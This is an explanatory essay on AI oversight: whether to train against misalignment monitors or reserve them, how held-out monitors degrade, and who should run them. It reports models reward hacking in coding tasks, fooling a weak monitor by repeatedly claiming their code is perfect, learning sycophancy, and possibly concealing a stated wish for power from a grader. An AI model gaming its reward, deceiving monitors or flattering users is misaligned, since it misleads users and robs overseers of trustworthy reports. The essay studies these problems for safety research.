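A company can act on a monitor's readings without training on them. After a bad reading, it can stop the run, return to an earlier version or change the design. In 2025, OpenAI used a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning and found two ways of cheating that worked in nearly all its training environments. Once engineers know about such a flaw, they can repair the tests so that cheating no longer earns reward. They can also redesign training so that honest work earns more reward. When Wong and colleagues mixed easier problems into the training set, the share of unmonitored runs that learned to cheat fell from 100% to 60%.

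*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a numerical argument for reserving a monitor to test trained models rather than training on its results. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training runs produce an aligned model, one with the aims its developer intended. The monitor passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 runs, nine aligned and nine misaligned models pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer trains on the monitor's results instead, and a misaligned model needs only a slight change to pass, then nearly every model passes and the chance stays at about 10%.

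If the developer reserves the test, it needs five or six runs on average to get one that passes, because only 18% do. The argument for reserving the test also depends on some of the developer's methods working. If just 1% of runs give an aligned model and the test is only twice as likely to pass an aligned model as a misaligned one, a pass raises the chance that the model is aligned to only 2%.

A monitor can also get worse when it isn't used in training. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports experiments that trained a small model against one monitor and kept others out of the reward. In one run, the model learned to fool a weak monitor by declaring hundreds of times that its code was perfect. Given a random pair of one cheating and one honest program, a much stronger held-out monitor could at first identify the cheating one 99.6% of the time. By the end of the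 run, this had fallen to 81%, because honest programs now contained the same suspicious claims. Training against a strong monitor seemed to improve most of the others. The experiments used one model and one kind of task, so these patterns may not hold elsewhere.

Checking a reserved monitor several times during training would reveal this decline sooner. But a company that adjusts its training after every check, and keeps whatever improves the reading, is optimising for that monitor's readings too, because it is again picking the best of many candidates.

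### Replacing and refreshing monitors

Rotating monitors gives a model less time to learn any one monitor's weaknesses, but this works only if their weaknesses differ. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy on the outputs of cheating and honest programs. Three judges from other developers lost 30% to 34%, even though the model had never trained against them. Swapping one judge for another would therefore have recovered little of that accuracy. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better instructions might help more.

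Sometimes a monitor needs only a new threshold. Suppose cheating used to score 0.9 for suspicion and honest work 0.1, and cheating now scores 0.4. A monitor that raises the alarm at 0.5 will miss the cheating, but one that raises it at 0.25 will catch it. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found signs that this kind of failure is the more common one in reserved monitors. Finding the right threshold requires some recent cases whose true status is known, which a random audit can supply.

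Tests also stop being useful when every model passes. OpenAI found that its models scored almost perfectly on its standard set of requests for disallowed content, so the set no longer showed whether a new model was safer. For GPT-5 it published results on a harder set, built to resemble real conversations, and planned to drop the old one. Random audits automatically draw new cases, but the same inspectors will keep missing the kinds of harm they don't recognise.

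### Who runs the monitor

People can also select on noise. Suppose an unsafe model has an independent 10% chance of passing a test on each attempt. A team that wants to release the model may find reasons to repeat a failed test, and with five attempts the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Someone who gains nothing from a pass is more likely to set the number of attempts in advance and report the failures.

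That person also needs the power to delay a release, because a company can overrule a warning, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Outsiders have more freedom to object, but they depend on the company for information. OpenAI showed an early draft of its post on accidental grading to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions. In its review, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

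The review also describes a harm that OpenAI's measurements could miss. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected cases, and the grader penalizes it only in those cases. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without changing its overall monitoring score. OpenAI staff thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. The amount of training involved, which affects how much damage a weak penalty could do, was also commercially sensitive. According to the review, a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting favorable evidence would have no reason to be convinced.

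Closer access to a company could help an evaluator with this, though it may also make the evaluator more dependent on the company. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has announced a pilot towards embedding its evaluations at OpenAI. The two already work together on research. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), an Apollo paper on why some traits become more common during training, has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood.

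### Training on the measured harm

Keeping every harm measurement out of training also has a drawback, because optimisation sacrifices things of value that the objective omits. A company that can measure a harm can add that measurement to the objective. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues that developers should be more open to doing this, but accepts that it also partly optimises for misbehaviour that is harder to see.

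*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies to the argument for reserving the test. In that argument, each run had a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, and a model that passed the test had a 50% chance of being aligned. Suppose training on the test raises the chance per run to 50%, because it changes the model's aims as well as its answers, but 80% of the remaining misaligned models now pass. If every aligned model passes, 50 aligned and 40 misaligned models out of 100 pass, so a model that passes has a 56% chance of being aligned. The developer also needs far fewer runs. But if training on the test raises the share of aligned models only to 20%, the chance after a pass is 20/(20 + 64) = 24%, and reserving the test would have been better. Developers rarely know these numbers and need a separate measurement to estimate them.

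Some experiments show gains. Wong and colleagues also trained their model to answer patients' questions, with a reward that gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. When they used a more capable judge, made it flag answers more readily and added easier questions, sycophancy fell to the level of a model whose reward gave no such credit, and accuracy did not suffer. A similar judge stopped the model from inventing facts in short biographies, where a simpler one had had no effect. Replacing the judge with a probe improved the biographies only slightly. The researchers could check these results against doctors' answers and known facts, which a chatbot company lacks for most conversations.

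How a reading enters training also matters. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested monitors that read a model's internal activity, using the same 553 labelled responses before and after training. When training had used the monitor's score only to adjust the model's reward, the monitor still flagged nearly all the cheating. When training had lowered the score directly, by calculating which internal changes would reduce it, the monitor flagged nothing. Wong and colleagues, however, found that adjusting the reward alone can shift a model's internal activity away from what a probe detects. Discarding flagged answers prevented that shift in their experiments, although the model could still learn kinds of cheating that the probe had never recognised.

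Whether a measurement is good enough to use in training depends on how well it holds up under that training, and its accuracy beforehand does not show this. The four judges that Wong and colleagues compared were similarly accurate at the start, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* likewise predicts that training against a detector will be more useful the more robust the detector is.

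*GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI as saying that it scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward, which made a measured harm part of the training objective. GPT-5 was later much less sycophantic than GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests. If those tests relied on a similar grader, some of the measured improvement could come from GPT-5 flattering users in ways the grader does not recognise. A new monitor would need different evidence, such as from auditors who ask users months later whether the advice they took turned out to be right.
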